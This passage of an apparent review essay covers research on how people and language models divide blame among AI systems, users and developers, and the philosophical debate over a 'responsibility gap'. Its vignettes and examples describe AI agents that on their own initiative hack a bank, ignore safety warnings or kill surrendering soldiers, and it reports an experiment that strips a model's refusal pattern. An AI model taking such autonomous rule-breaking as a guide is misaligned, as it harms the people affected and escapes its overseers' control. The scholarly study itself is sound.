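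The driverless-car study suggested the opposite, because the models there tended not to hold a machine responsible by itself. The two findings don't strictly conflict, since the members of a team in a collaborative task are all the same kind of party, and whether one of them can be responsible at all isn't in question. But both findings could apply to a case involving an AI, and the published evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger, so it doesn't support a confident prediction of how a current model will divide blame between an AI and its user.

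### Agents that judge their own failures

In all these studies, the model judges a case as an outsider. Okada and colleagues (November 2026) instead had agents divide credit and blame for events they had taken part in. Pairs of agents played a food-gathering game that pairs of people had played in an earlier study. Each player chose one of nine places, and the further ones offered more food but a greater risk of being caught by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. Each player then divided the credit or blame between the two.

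People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents did the same by only 0.031. Both also took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. This effect was stronger after a failure than after a success for people, but weaker for agents. A person who had gone three places further than their partner took about 0.20 more of the blame for being caught than one who had chosen the same place as their partner, while an agent took about 0.11 more.

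On average, these agents were less self-serving than people, but more lenient toward an agent whose bold choice went wrong. If agents at work behave like this, one agent's report on a joint failure may understate the role of whichever agent took the biggest risk. The effect was small, and the losses in the game were invented. The agents were also all copies of one model, so the game doesn't show how an agent would divide blame with a human.

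Okada and colleagues also warn against using agents' statements about responsibility to predict what they will do. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome when choosing were less self-serving about blame (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was weaker among agents (−0.15), and it practically vanished once the researchers adjusted for how far apart the partners' choices were. They report that adjustment only for the agents, so the figures to compare are −0.25 and −0.15, which differ moderately.

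### What 2026 models say about the AI company

There is little public evidence on whether current models would hold the AI, the user or the company responsible. In *AI Roundtable Debate*, a poll by the software vendor Opper, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, discussed who bears moral responsibility when an AI causes harm. After the discussion, all six chose "The AI Company". Kimi K2.5 argued that companies have the "agency, resources, and control" and that users typically don't understand how the system might fail.

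The six votes are a reason to run a proper study, but they aren't evidence of what models think. Each model read the others' arguments before voting, so the votes aren't independent. The models answered one general question, with no facts about who had done what, and each could name only one party.

A vote for the company also wouldn't show that models differ from people. Most mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study never assigned the AI any fault, though they were applying a legal definition. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI heavily but blamed a careless developer even more. People and models could therefore agree on who is most to blame and still disagree widely about how much blame the AI deserves.

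### Why a model might agree with people

If a current model rated the bank cases just as people do, it could be for at least three reasons. How far the agreement would extend to new cases would depend on which of them applied.

The simplest explanation is that the model learned people's opinions from text. A model trained on many articles about driverless cars could pick up the hostility in them. Chu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the bias, because GPT-4 also showed it in a story written for the study and because the models disagreed with people on some questions. Neither reason is strong. A model can't copy published answers to a new story, but it can still apply an attitude it learned elsewhere. The disagreements could also come from text, since human writing includes the argument that machines have no intentions.

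Agreement of this kind tends to break down when a small change of wording greatly changes the meaning. This happened in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, which concludes that models generalise from similar text more than from similar meaning. In the bank story, telling the machine to break into the accounts and telling it not to would involve similar wording but should produce very different ratings of the user.

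Alternatively, the model may work through the same considerations as people. The best evidence comes from *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, which found that altering a model's internal representation of intention or duty shifts its ratings in the direction that attribution theory predicts. The same study found that among 23 open models, the larger ones agreed with the human experts more often. Size accounted for 77% of the variation in agreement, although developers also tend to train larger models differently.

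However, a model can agree with the experts to some extent without such reasoning. The researchers also trained a simple text classifier, based on the language model mBERT, on the experts' answers. It matched those answers on 43.5% of the responsibility questions, about as often as Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (43.1%). The classifier only learned which texts go with which labels, without any reasoning about what anyone intended. A model's agreement with the experts is therefore evidence of shared reasoning only if it is clearly higher than the classifier's.

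The driverless-car results also count against the idea that models reason as people do, at least for the two older models. Hidalgo and colleagues suggested that people judge machines more harshly because they see the machines' actions as more intentional. The models rated those actions as less intentional but more harmful. Liu and Du instead attributed the harsher judgments to stronger negative feelings about crashes caused by machines. GPT-4 reported stronger feelings about these crashes, but Chu and colleagues doubt that it has feelings that could influence its judgment. In their own Study 3, people blamed the machine more without reporting stronger feelings, so this explanation doesn't always hold for people either.

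### Training on what to say about AI

The third possible reason applies especially to cases involving an AI. Developers train their models on how to talk about AI, and a model may apply that training when it judges another system. Anthropic publishes one such text, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and express uncertainty about whether Claude has any consciousness or moral status. According to the document, its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A Claude model that hesitates to call an AI blameworthy may be reflecting this uncertainty rather than anything in the vignette.

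Such training could also produce agreement with people. *Avoiding harm*, an unofficial copy of a chapter of the constitution, contains the rule that what Claude does without instructions must generally meet a higher standard than what a user or operator explicitly requests. Carro and Lagnado's participants similarly blamed the AI more when it had chosen the hack than when the user had ordered it. If a Claude model gave similar ratings, this could be because its developer had taught it this distinction. But the rule is about Claude's own conduct, and Claude might not apply it to other systems.

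Experimental evidence suggests that safety training changes how models describe AI. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models from Google and Meta. They removed the internal pattern that makes the models refuse harmful requests, and asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which various things have minds.

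| What the models rated | With safety training intact | With the refusal pattern removed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |

With their safety training intact, the models rated chatbots and technology almost exactly as 500 people did. Removing the refusal pattern raised both ratings well above people's, but brought the models' ratings of animals closer to people's. The agreement about chatbots and technology therefore seems to depend partly on safety training, which also widened the models' disagreement with people about animals.

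Kim and colleagues did not ask about blame, and a model that attributes more mind to a chatbot won't necessarily blame it more. Removing the refusal pattern may also affect other parts of the model's behaviour, so it isn't the same as never having trained the model to be safe. General confusion is unlikely to explain the results, since the models' ratings of human minds and their scores on reasoning tests did not change significantly. But the models are small and much less capable than current ones.

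### How to tell the explanations apart

A good first step in separating these explanations is to compare the same model before and after its developer trained it to be a safe assistant. If the model already blames an AI less than a human for the same conduct before that training, it learned this from text. If the difference appears only afterwards, the training caused it. Researchers can make this comparison only with open models whose earlier versions are public. The earlier version continues texts instead of answering questions, so it needs a different prompt, and researchers should first check that it can follow the story.

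Researchers can test whether models and people share the same reasoning by making the wording of a case conflict with its facts. In their loss-of-control story, Carro and Lagnado write that the AI acted "autonomously". A researcher could move that word from this version, where the AI chooses to hack, to the version where the user orders the hack. A model that responds to the facts will still blame the AI more when it chooses the crime, while a model that responds to the word will blame it more when the user orders the crime. People should read the altered versions too, because the word may also influence them.

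A direct comparison of people and models should look at how ratings change between versions as well as their level. People gave the bank-robbing AI 47 points of blame for following the order and 74 for choosing the hack. Suppose a model gave it 20 and 47. Its ratings would be 27 points below people's in both versions but would rise by the same amount as theirs. The model would assign less blame to the AI overall, but a change of control would affect its ratings just as it affects people's. A model that gave 60 in both versions would be closer to people on each rating, but its ratings would not depend on who had chosen the crime.

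For developer failures, the researcher should look at how the developer's rating changes when a warning is added. The kidney study's most definite prediction here is that models should distinguish more sharply than people between a developer that could have discovered the fault and one that could not. Testing this requires a developer of each kind, the same AI behaviour in both versions, and sessions with separate questions about the AI and the company.

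## What the ratings show about perceived agency

People gave the bank-robbing AI 47 points of blame when it followed an order and 74 when it chose the crime. The bank experiments did not measure enough to show why. People may have seen the AI as a tool when it obeyed and as an agent when it acted on its own, but there are at least three other explanations.

### Four explanations and what they predict

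The obvious explanation for why raters blame the AI is perceived agency, the belief that it can plan, decide and control itself. This belief is about what the system can do, and it needn't change from one story to the next.

Raters may instead be responding to perceived autonomy, or how free the AI seemed to be in the situation. An AI that picked its own method could have picked another, which doesn't seem true of one that followed an order. Nyilasy and colleagues distinguish perceived autonomy from perceived mind because even a very capable AI can have little freedom to act, depending on how people organise the team.

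Another possible explanation is that raters blame whoever broke a norm. In the heating story, Hearth ignores a warning only in the loss-of-control version. Raters may also blame the AI because no human in the story has done anything clearly wrong.

The table gives the blame that each explanation predicts for the AI.

| Explanation | User failure | Developer failure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
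| Perceived agency | Same as in the other cases, if the system is the same | Same, or lower if the fault makes the AI look incapable | Same as in the other cases |
| Perceived autonomy | Low, because it followed an order | Low, because it malfunctioned | High, because it could have done otherwise |
| Breach of a norm | High if the order was to break a rule that also binds the AI, otherwise low | Low, because the developer broke the norm | High if the AI broke a rule, otherwise low |
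| No better candidate | Low, because the user is at fault | Low, because the developer is at fault | High, unless a careless human is also involved |

Autonomy, norms and the lack of a better candidate can all explain why an AI gets the most blame in a loss of control, so that finding doesn't favour any one of them. Perceived agency predicts the same pattern if raters infer the AI's agency from what it does in the story. Otherwise, it predicts no difference.

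### Making an AI seem more like a person

The most direct way to test whether perceived agency affects blame is to vary how much agency the AI seems to have. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) came close to doing this. It first surveyed 180 people, who read about harms based on real incidents, such as an AI that gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Most of these cases resemble developer failures. Participants divided responsibility among four parties, giving programmers 40% on average, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. Joo collected the answers in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so people might divide responsibility differently now.

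Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the responsibility. That share correlated at 0.36 with perceived agency and 0.39 with perceived experience. When Joo put both into one statistical model, each extra point of perceived experience on a seven-point scale was associated with 4.1 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, and each extra point of perceived agency with only 1.0. This is surprising because in the original survey by Gray and colleagues, deserved punishment was associated with agency and hardly at all with experience.

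Joo then ran two experiments. In one, 163 people read about an AI that either had no name or was called Tay and had a biography describing a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of the AI's fault averaged 2.36 without the name and biography and 3.03 with them. Ratings of the programmer and the company also rose slightly, though not significantly, so there was no sign that blame had shifted from the humans to the AI.

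In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some also read that it was called Tony, had "situational awareness", could make "intentional decisions" and liked to play the guitar. They assigned the AI 10.2% of the responsibility, compared with 5.8% among those who didn't read this description, and the company 23.2%, compared with 29.5%. Both differences were only just significant in Joo's one-tailed tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.08 and 0.09.

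Giving an AI a personality therefore seems to increase its blame a little, but this may not be because people see more agency in it. Tay's biography doesn't mention planning or self-control, yet it raised perceived agency (from 2.88 to 3.69) as well as perceived experience (from 1.48 to 2.06). Tony's description mentions decisions, but the agency questions asked whether the AI was aware of its surroundings and could make intentional decisions, so participants could raise its score by repeating what they had read. An AI that makes its own decisions may also seem freer, and the experiment can't separate perceived freedom from perceived agency.

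It is hard to change one of these perceptions without changing the others. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described a fictional assistant, Corion, to several groups of Americans. Corion's average autonomy score was 75 out of 100 when the description said it could turn itself on and change its own goals, and 12 when the description said it couldn't. Saying it had these abilities also raised ratings of its capacity to feel by about 30 points. In a separate experiment, a description of Corion's feelings that didn't mention independence raised its autonomy score by about 37 points.

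Pauketat and colleagues asked about autonomy as a set of general abilities, such as deciding one's own goals, so they measured something closer to perceived agency than to freedom in one situation. They did not ask about blame. Still, their results suggest that the bank stories, which say that the AI acted "autonomously", may have led participants to see more of a mind in the AI as well as more freedom.

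### Human-like wording in general texts

Critics of human-like language about AI often assume it changes whom people hold responsible. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested this with 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version says nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other has "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility in six short cases of harm.

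The human-like wording had little or no immediate effect on the rankings. The study's Bayes factors for the user, the developer and the AI were all between 6 and 7.5 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were that many times as likely if the wording did not affect a party's rank as if it did.

The remaining 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which changed some of their views within a single session. On five-point scales, their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. But their rankings of how responsible users and developers were stayed much the same. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed the AI's rank or participants' worries about humans losing control.

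Perceived agency may still affect responsibility. The researchers didn't ask how far participants thought AI could plan or decide, so the human-like wording may have left perceived agency unchanged. The cases also gave the AI little opportunity to choose anything harmful. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. Finally, the texts described AI in general and participants then judged unrelated cases, whereas Joo's biographies described the AI that did the harm.

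### Clever machines and responsible machines

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems, along with animals, objects, humans and a corporation, on scales from 0 to 100. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each system. If perceived agency determined responsibility, the AIs that seem best at planning would also seem the most responsible.

| AI system | Result for mental agency | Result for moral agency |
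|---|---|---|
| Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy | Highest of the 14 (39) | Third lowest |
| AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go | Second highest | Second lowest |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving car | Among the highest | Highest (55) |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | Among the lowest | Lowest (23) |

Each ten-point increase in perceived agency was associated with a 2.8-point increase in moral agency, and each ten-point increase in perceived experience with a 2.6-point increase. Together, the two accounted for only 11% of the variation in moral agency. Average perceived agency ranged from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, which would predict a difference of about 5 points in moral agency, but the Roomba and the Tesla differed by 31 points in moral agency.

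Ladak and colleagues suggest that people also consider how much harm a system could do. A car can kill someone, whereas a board-game program is unlikely to hurt anybody. The questions may have encouraged this, since one of the two about moral agency asked how wrong it would be for the system to harm a person. The other asked how much the system would deserve to be held responsible for an unspecified bad outcome, which participants had to imagine.

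Under some conditions, people may even assign less responsibility to a machine that seems cleverer. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 Japanese participants played a game for money with a human, a small robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose either to ask for more money or to give way. A player won the most by asking for more while the other gave way, and both lost money if both asked for more. All three partners followed a random sequence of choices. The researchers exaggerated how much earlier players had won so that participants would be disappointed with their own winnings.

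Participants then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the disappointing result. Those who saw more agency in the robot considered it less responsible compared with themselves (a correlation of −0.43), while those who saw more experience in it considered it more responsible (0.34). Neither correlation was significant for the computer.

Kawai and colleagues think that when nobody knows who caused a failure, people doubt that an intelligent robot did. That fits the path model, in which raters decide who caused the outcome before they consider the agent's mind. In the bank story, the AI clearly emptied the accounts, so perceived agency could still increase its blame. The game was small, involved little money and asked people to judge themselves, but it suggests that perceived agency does not always affect responsibility in the same way.

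In the surveys by Joo and by Ladak and colleagues, as in the robot game, people who saw more *experience* in a machine held it more responsible. Joo suggests that an AI must be able to understand feelings before it can grasp what it has done to someone. Another possibility is that most people see almost no experience in machines, so those who give higher scores may simply be inclined to treat machines as people in every respect. Either way, researchers who measure only perceived agency may mistake an effect of perceived experience for an effect of agency.

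### Guilty minds without equal guilt

People also attribute specific states of mind to machines, such as knowing that an act will cause harm. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot able to "take his own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether the season was dry, so that many people fell ill, or rainy, so that nobody did.

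Overall, participants ascribed knowledge and desire to the robot about as much as to the employee and the company. To check whether people meant this only loosely, Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, such as saying that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants didn't prefer these for the robot. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the story itself told them what the robot knew.

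Participants nevertheless blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee in most versions. So people may blame a human and a machine differently even when they see similar knowledge and desire in both. But knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent did, and all three agents got much more blame when they knew about the pollution.

Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is truly responsible, which would support the idea that blame for an AI depends on whether there is someone better to blame. But the effect was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't. Participants also rated only the robot, so we can't tell whether they had a human in mind.

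### Testing the four explanations

A general belief that AI systems have agency can't explain why blame for the bank-robbing AI rose by 26 points when it chose the crime. Carro and Lagnado varied how independently the AI acted but kept its other qualities the same, such as its effectiveness and range of abilities. In their first study, only 6% of participants' explanations mentioned the AI's capability, while 20% mentioned its autonomy. Perceived agency may still help explain why people blame an AI at all, since raters who see no agency in software would presumably assign it no blame in any version.

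Perceived autonomy explains the rise more easily, because the AI had no apparent choice in one version and a wide choice in the other. It also accounted for part of the effect in the lending teams, but ratings of the AI's mind did not.

But more independence doesn't always bring more blame. Participants blamed the AI equally whether it chose only the means or both the means and the goal. In the large survey on punishing machines, Lima and colleagues described each offender (a human, a robot or an AI program) as either completely autonomous or supervised. Autonomy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in responsibility ratings, compared with 35% for the type of offender. People seem to care much more about whether the AI could have avoided the harmful act than about how independent it is otherwise.

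A broken norm can't by itself explain the 26 points either, because the AI breaks into the bank in both versions. It could explain why an AI that only follows orders still gets 47 points, and why choosing the goal adds nothing, since the crime is the same. People don't need to see a mind for a broken norm to affect blame, since in *Crossed Wires* a broken rule affected how much participants blamed a piece of wire. Norms and autonomy may also interact, because a rater may think a rule binds only someone who can refuse to break it.

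When raters score each party separately, the lack of anyone better to blame seems to explain little of the AI's blame. Adding a careless developer to the bank story did not significantly lower the AI's score. The presence of another party is likely to matter more when raters divide a fixed total. In Joo's survey, respondents divided 100% among the AI and three human parties and gave the AI only 8%, though the AI also hadn't chosen to do any harm.

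The best reading of the bank results is therefore that participants thought the AI had chosen the crime when it could have done something else. They need not have thought it had a mind or was more capable than the AI that obeyed. This conclusion is tentative because Carro and Lagnado did not measure perceived agency or autonomy directly, and no published experiment has varied all four factors in one story.

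### Agency in general and agency in one act

Someone can believe that AI systems are just software and still say that a particular system considered several options and chose a criminal one. Conversely, participants in the study by Ladak and colleagues thought Cicero was better at planning than the other AIs but assigned it little moral agency, though they weren't judging anything it had done.

It matters which of these beliefs a study measures. Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors about the AI systems they use in daily life, and found that perceived agency correlated only weakly (0.12) with the fault jurors gave an AI. Joo asked about the AI in the case and found a correlation of 0.36. The studies also differ in other ways, such as Joo's averaging of each person's answers over three cases, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Even so, people's views of their own chatbot may be a poor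 predictor of how they interpret a story about another system.

If Alicke is right about blame validation, a rater's anger with Hearth, the AI in the story, may lead them to decide that it planned the harm. Raters' general beliefs about AI are less vulnerable to this bias if the researcher collects them before anyone reads the story.

The distinction also affects how far a result generalises. A researcher can report that raters treated the AI as an agent in the bank case, but needs to test other cases, and preferably other systems, before claiming that people see AI as an agent in general.

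### What a language model's rating can show

If a person rates Hearth's ability to plan at 70 out of 100, that is evidence of what the person thinks of Hearth. The same rating from a language model shows how the model's text represents an AI like Hearth, given that prompt, but is not evidence that the model perceives agency in anything. The model's rating may reflect how people write about such systems or what the developer trained the model to say about AI.

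The representation is still worth measuring, because it may influence the model's verdicts and its answers to users. A researcher could strengthen a model's internal pattern for planning or self-control, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* did for intention, and check whether this changes the blame assigned to Hearth more than the blame assigned to a human caretaker.

A simpler method is to look at the model's wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* used GPT-5.4 to count phrases that describe an AI with a verb suited to humans or present it as acting rather than as a tool someone uses. When the researchers checked 100 writing samples by hand, 94% of the phrases GPT-5.4 had marked were correct, and it had marked 92% of the phrases they found.

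The same count would work on the explanations models give for their verdicts. "Hearth decided to ignore the email" presents Hearth as an agent, while "the software was set up to reduce costs" does not. Models tend to repeat the wording of their prompt, so the researcher should write the story in both styles and count only the wording the model adds. If a model writes that Hearth "decided" even when Dana gave the order, the word is probably a habit and weak evidence of how the model interprets the case.

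### What a study would need to measure

A study can support a claim about perceived agency only if it measures perceived agency separately from the other explanations. The questions below do this for the heating case.

| What to measure | Example question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agency in general | How far can AI systems like Hearth make plans and work towards goals? | Everyone, some days before reading the story |
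| Agency in the act | How far did Hearth plan what it did? | Raters who don't assign blame |
| Experience | How far can Hearth feel pain or pleasure? | Raters who don't assign blame |
| Autonomy | How free was Hearth to leave the heating on? | Raters who don't assign blame |
| Breach of a norm | Did Hearth break a rule that applied to it? | Raters who don't assign blame |
| Other candidates | How much blame do Dana and Norvane each deserve? | The raters who also score Hearth's blame |

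With separate raters, the researcher can compare only the averages for each version, and can't tell whether the individuals who saw more agency also assigned more blame. A second sample in which everyone answers all the questions, and half rate blame last, would show whether the order matters.

Questions about agency should not mention morality, which the original scale by Gray and colleagues counted as part of agency. The story should also avoid the words that appear in the questions, or raters may simply repeat them, as Joo's participants could have done.

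To show that perceived agency affects blame, a researcher has to vary it as well as measure it, while keeping the AI's freedom the same. The researcher could describe Hearth either as a system that plans a whole building's heating, repairs and budget months ahead or as one that handles one day's heating at a time. Under each description, Hearth would either follow Dana's order to treat flat 12 as empty or decide to do so itself. This gives four versions, all with the same rule about occupied flats and the same careful developer.

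If perceived agency matters regardless of the situation, the more capable Hearth should get more blame even when it follows an order. If only autonomy matters, deciding for itself should increase Hearth's blame by the same amount whatever its abilities. If deciding for itself increases the capable Hearth's blame more, raters are combining agency and autonomy. Before drawing any of these conclusions, the researcher should check that the descriptions changed perceived agency without changing perceived autonomy or experience. The results for Corion suggest that writing such descriptions will take several attempts.

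Such a study has to be large. Joo's second experiment, with about 50 people in each group, found a difference of 0.35 standard deviations in the AI's share of responsibility. A study needs about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size with a two-tailed test. To show that the difference appears only when Hearth has a choice, it needs about 260 people for each of the four versions, or just over 1,000 in total.

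## Whether the raters are right

A study large enough to measure quite precisely how much people blame Hearth still can't settle how much blame Hearth deserves, because most people can be wrong about a moral question. When the AI in the bank story chose to steal, participants gave it 74 points of blame and gave 50 to the user, who had only asked for money. Some philosophers would give both of them close to zero.

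### The argument for a responsibility gap

The classic argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and has four steps.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what they do and what follows from it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it will do.
3. Some of its actions are therefore ones that no human could foresee or control.
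4. No human is responsible for those actions.

Matthias starts from how we assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If someone burns down their house with a candle, we hold them responsible, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Users have control over a product because they know what it will do, either from an operating manual or, in the case of a candle, from common knowledge.

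Learning machines upset this arrangement. A programmer who writes every line of a program can explain and correct it, but Matthias regards neural networks as black boxes. Researchers can now read some of what a network represents, as the work with probes showed, but far from all. A system that learns by trial and error while in use will also make mistakes as part of learning, and a human cannot always supervise it. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, which nobody would need if a specialist were there to check every diagnosis.

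One of Matthias's examples closely resembles a loss of control. A robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around a flat and injures a child. Nobody told it to gallop. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

### Why not the machine?

Matthias considers the responsibility of the humans, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also considers that of the machine. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources.

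Sparrow argues that the designers aren't responsible unless they were negligent, because the aircraft made a choice they didn't program or predict. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. A commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that miss, but the aircraft picks its own targets, so Sparrow thinks it would eventually be unfair to hold the commander responsible too.

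The remaining candidate is the machine, but Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment has to make it suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us. We would also have to feel that we had wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this condition, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

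Sparrow's argument assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is doubtful even for humans. If a nightclub hires a guard it knows to be violent, both the guard and the club are responsible when he beats up a customer. Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't fully understand them. Yet most people would surely hold a commander who sends children into battle more responsible for the result. An AI's independence therefore doesn't by itself excuse the humans involved, though they might be excused if they couldn't have known what it would do.

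### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates compensation for harm from punishment. Compensation is the easier problem, because the law can make companies pay without proof of fault, or pay victims from a public fund. But Danaher cites evidence that people who see harm also want to punish someone who deserves it. On the standard theory of retribution, a person deserves punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Robots lack the mental capacities to meet this standard, and their makers often won't have met it either. Danaher argues that as robots cause more harm, people will increasingly want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, a mismatch he calls a retribution gap.

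He adds that even when a company has done something wrong, hundreds of people may have built the system, and perhaps no one person's part in it was as serious as the harm. He worries that people will then look for scapegoats or lose respect for the law. He also sees an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to focus less on retribution.

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the wish to punish doesn't justify punishing anyone. On his account, anger evolved because punishing had useful effects, such as deterrence, so feeling angry is poor evidence that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer whether or not the punishment does any good. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, he notes, people in Arizona threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, but the vans belonged to Waymo, a different company. Kraaijeveld suggests that people train themselves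 out of such reactions by rehearsing a plan to think that retribution isn't the answer if a robot does harm and they can't identify anyone to blame.

The evolutionary argument applies to every case, as Kraaijeveld accepts, so someone who relies on it can't treat even their anger at a human murderer as evidence. But we don't need the argument to see what was wrong in Arizona, because wanting a culprit doesn't show that there is one.

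### Four replies, and the AI that chose to steal

One reply to Matthias is that developers knowingly take a risk. Suppose an agent commits a crime in one of every million tasks, and customers give it ten million tasks a month. The developer can't predict the particular crimes, but should expect about ten a month. Matthias rejects such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine won't make a mistake. But a drinks company that knows one bottle in a million contains glass can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know which one. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) cites Köhler and colleagues, who argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. He calls this "a different point",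 but it is most of what matters in deciding whom to blame.

The reply has a limit because, as Danaher argues, it would be unfair to call a company grossly negligent merely for building an autonomous machine, since we don't treat the makers of other useful devices that way. That judgement depends on what the company knew, what precautions it took and how useful the machine is. After the attack on Hugging Face, no developer can plausibly claim it never imagined an agent breaking into someone else's computers to reach a goal. But if Norvane tested Hearth thoroughly, warned its customers and made heating safer overall, it is hard to say what the company did wrong.

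Another reply is that the developer had control earlier. A drunk driver may have had little control at the time of the crash, but chose to drink and drive. Likewise, a developer may be unable to stop an agent in the middle of a theft, but decided how to build the agent and when to release it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this idea into a standard for meaningful human control. The system has to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour has to be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects. The bank AI fails the first requirement because it didn't respond to a strong reason not to rob a bank.

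Tracing still requires foresight, but at an earlier time. We blame the drunk driver because everyone knows what alcohol does. If nobody at the developer could have known that the agent might steal, nobody is blameworthy for releasing it. If they didn't know because they didn't check, their ignorance is itself a fault. That supports the participants who gave 82 points of blame to the developer that had skimped on testing, and Sparrow could agree with them, since he makes an exception for negligence. In a large company, different people may each know part of what matters, as at OpenAI before the attack. The company may then be to blame even if no single employee is.

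People can also accept responsibility for something that wasn't their fault. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, where a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions Goetze's related proposal that people can be vicariously responsible for machines they are morally entangled with. If Norvane's chief executive had accepted blank check responsibility, the tenant would at least have someone who owed them an explanation, an apology and a remedy.

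But the promise wouldn't make the chief executive guilty. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for his troops' war crimes although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Many people think the verdict was unjust. Someone who accepts responsibility in advance would therefore have to answer for the harm but wouldn't deserve punishment for it. That person also needs real power over the system. If Norvane asked a junior engineer to sign the promise, it would create a moral crumple zone.

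Finally, there may be too many responsible parties instead of none. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that robots don't act independently of humans, and that we should look for the people they are working with. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) replies that even when we find these people, it is often unclear how to divide responsibility among them. AI agents make this harder. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed by Farrar (2026) for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes an agent that distributes a task across thousands of others, so that no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questions whether the chain of responsibility in such a system must have a single end.

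This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible. If the bank AI's developer ignored a warning and the user gave the AI unlimited internet access, both are still at fault even if we can't calculate their shares of the blame. Better records of what agents do would help. There is a real responsibility gap only if each person's contribution was too small or too reasonable to count as a fault.

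Some losses of control will still leave no human to blame. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the user was careful and the benefits justified the remaining risk, the humans did nothing wrong. Matthias says the same of a technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and notes that society bears the losses from such accidents. The AI case is more disturbing because the machine did something that would be a crime if a person had done it.

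This gap is narrower than Matthias suggests, and it shrinks with every incident that makes a risk better known. The gap also makes the user's 50 points hard to assess, and the bank story doesn't mention what the user knew. Asking an agent to "generate money quickly" is careless if people generally know that agents break rules to reach a goal, but if they don't, 50 is too high.

### Is it a mistake to blame the AI?

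Those who consider it a mistake usually argue that an AI lacks something that responsibility requires. Sparrow says it lacks the capacity to suffer, and Danaher says it lacks the right mental capacities. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes the strictest position. It treats the ability to be governed by norms as all or nothing, and argues that AI systems based on optimisation have none. On this view, the responsibility gap is a "mirage" that appears when people credit machines with partial agency, and all responsibility belongs to designers, deployers and operators.

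That last step doesn't follow, because even if an AI can't bear responsibility, there may be no human who does. The Mars vehicle has no moral standing either, but this doesn't make the technician responsible for the sandstorm.

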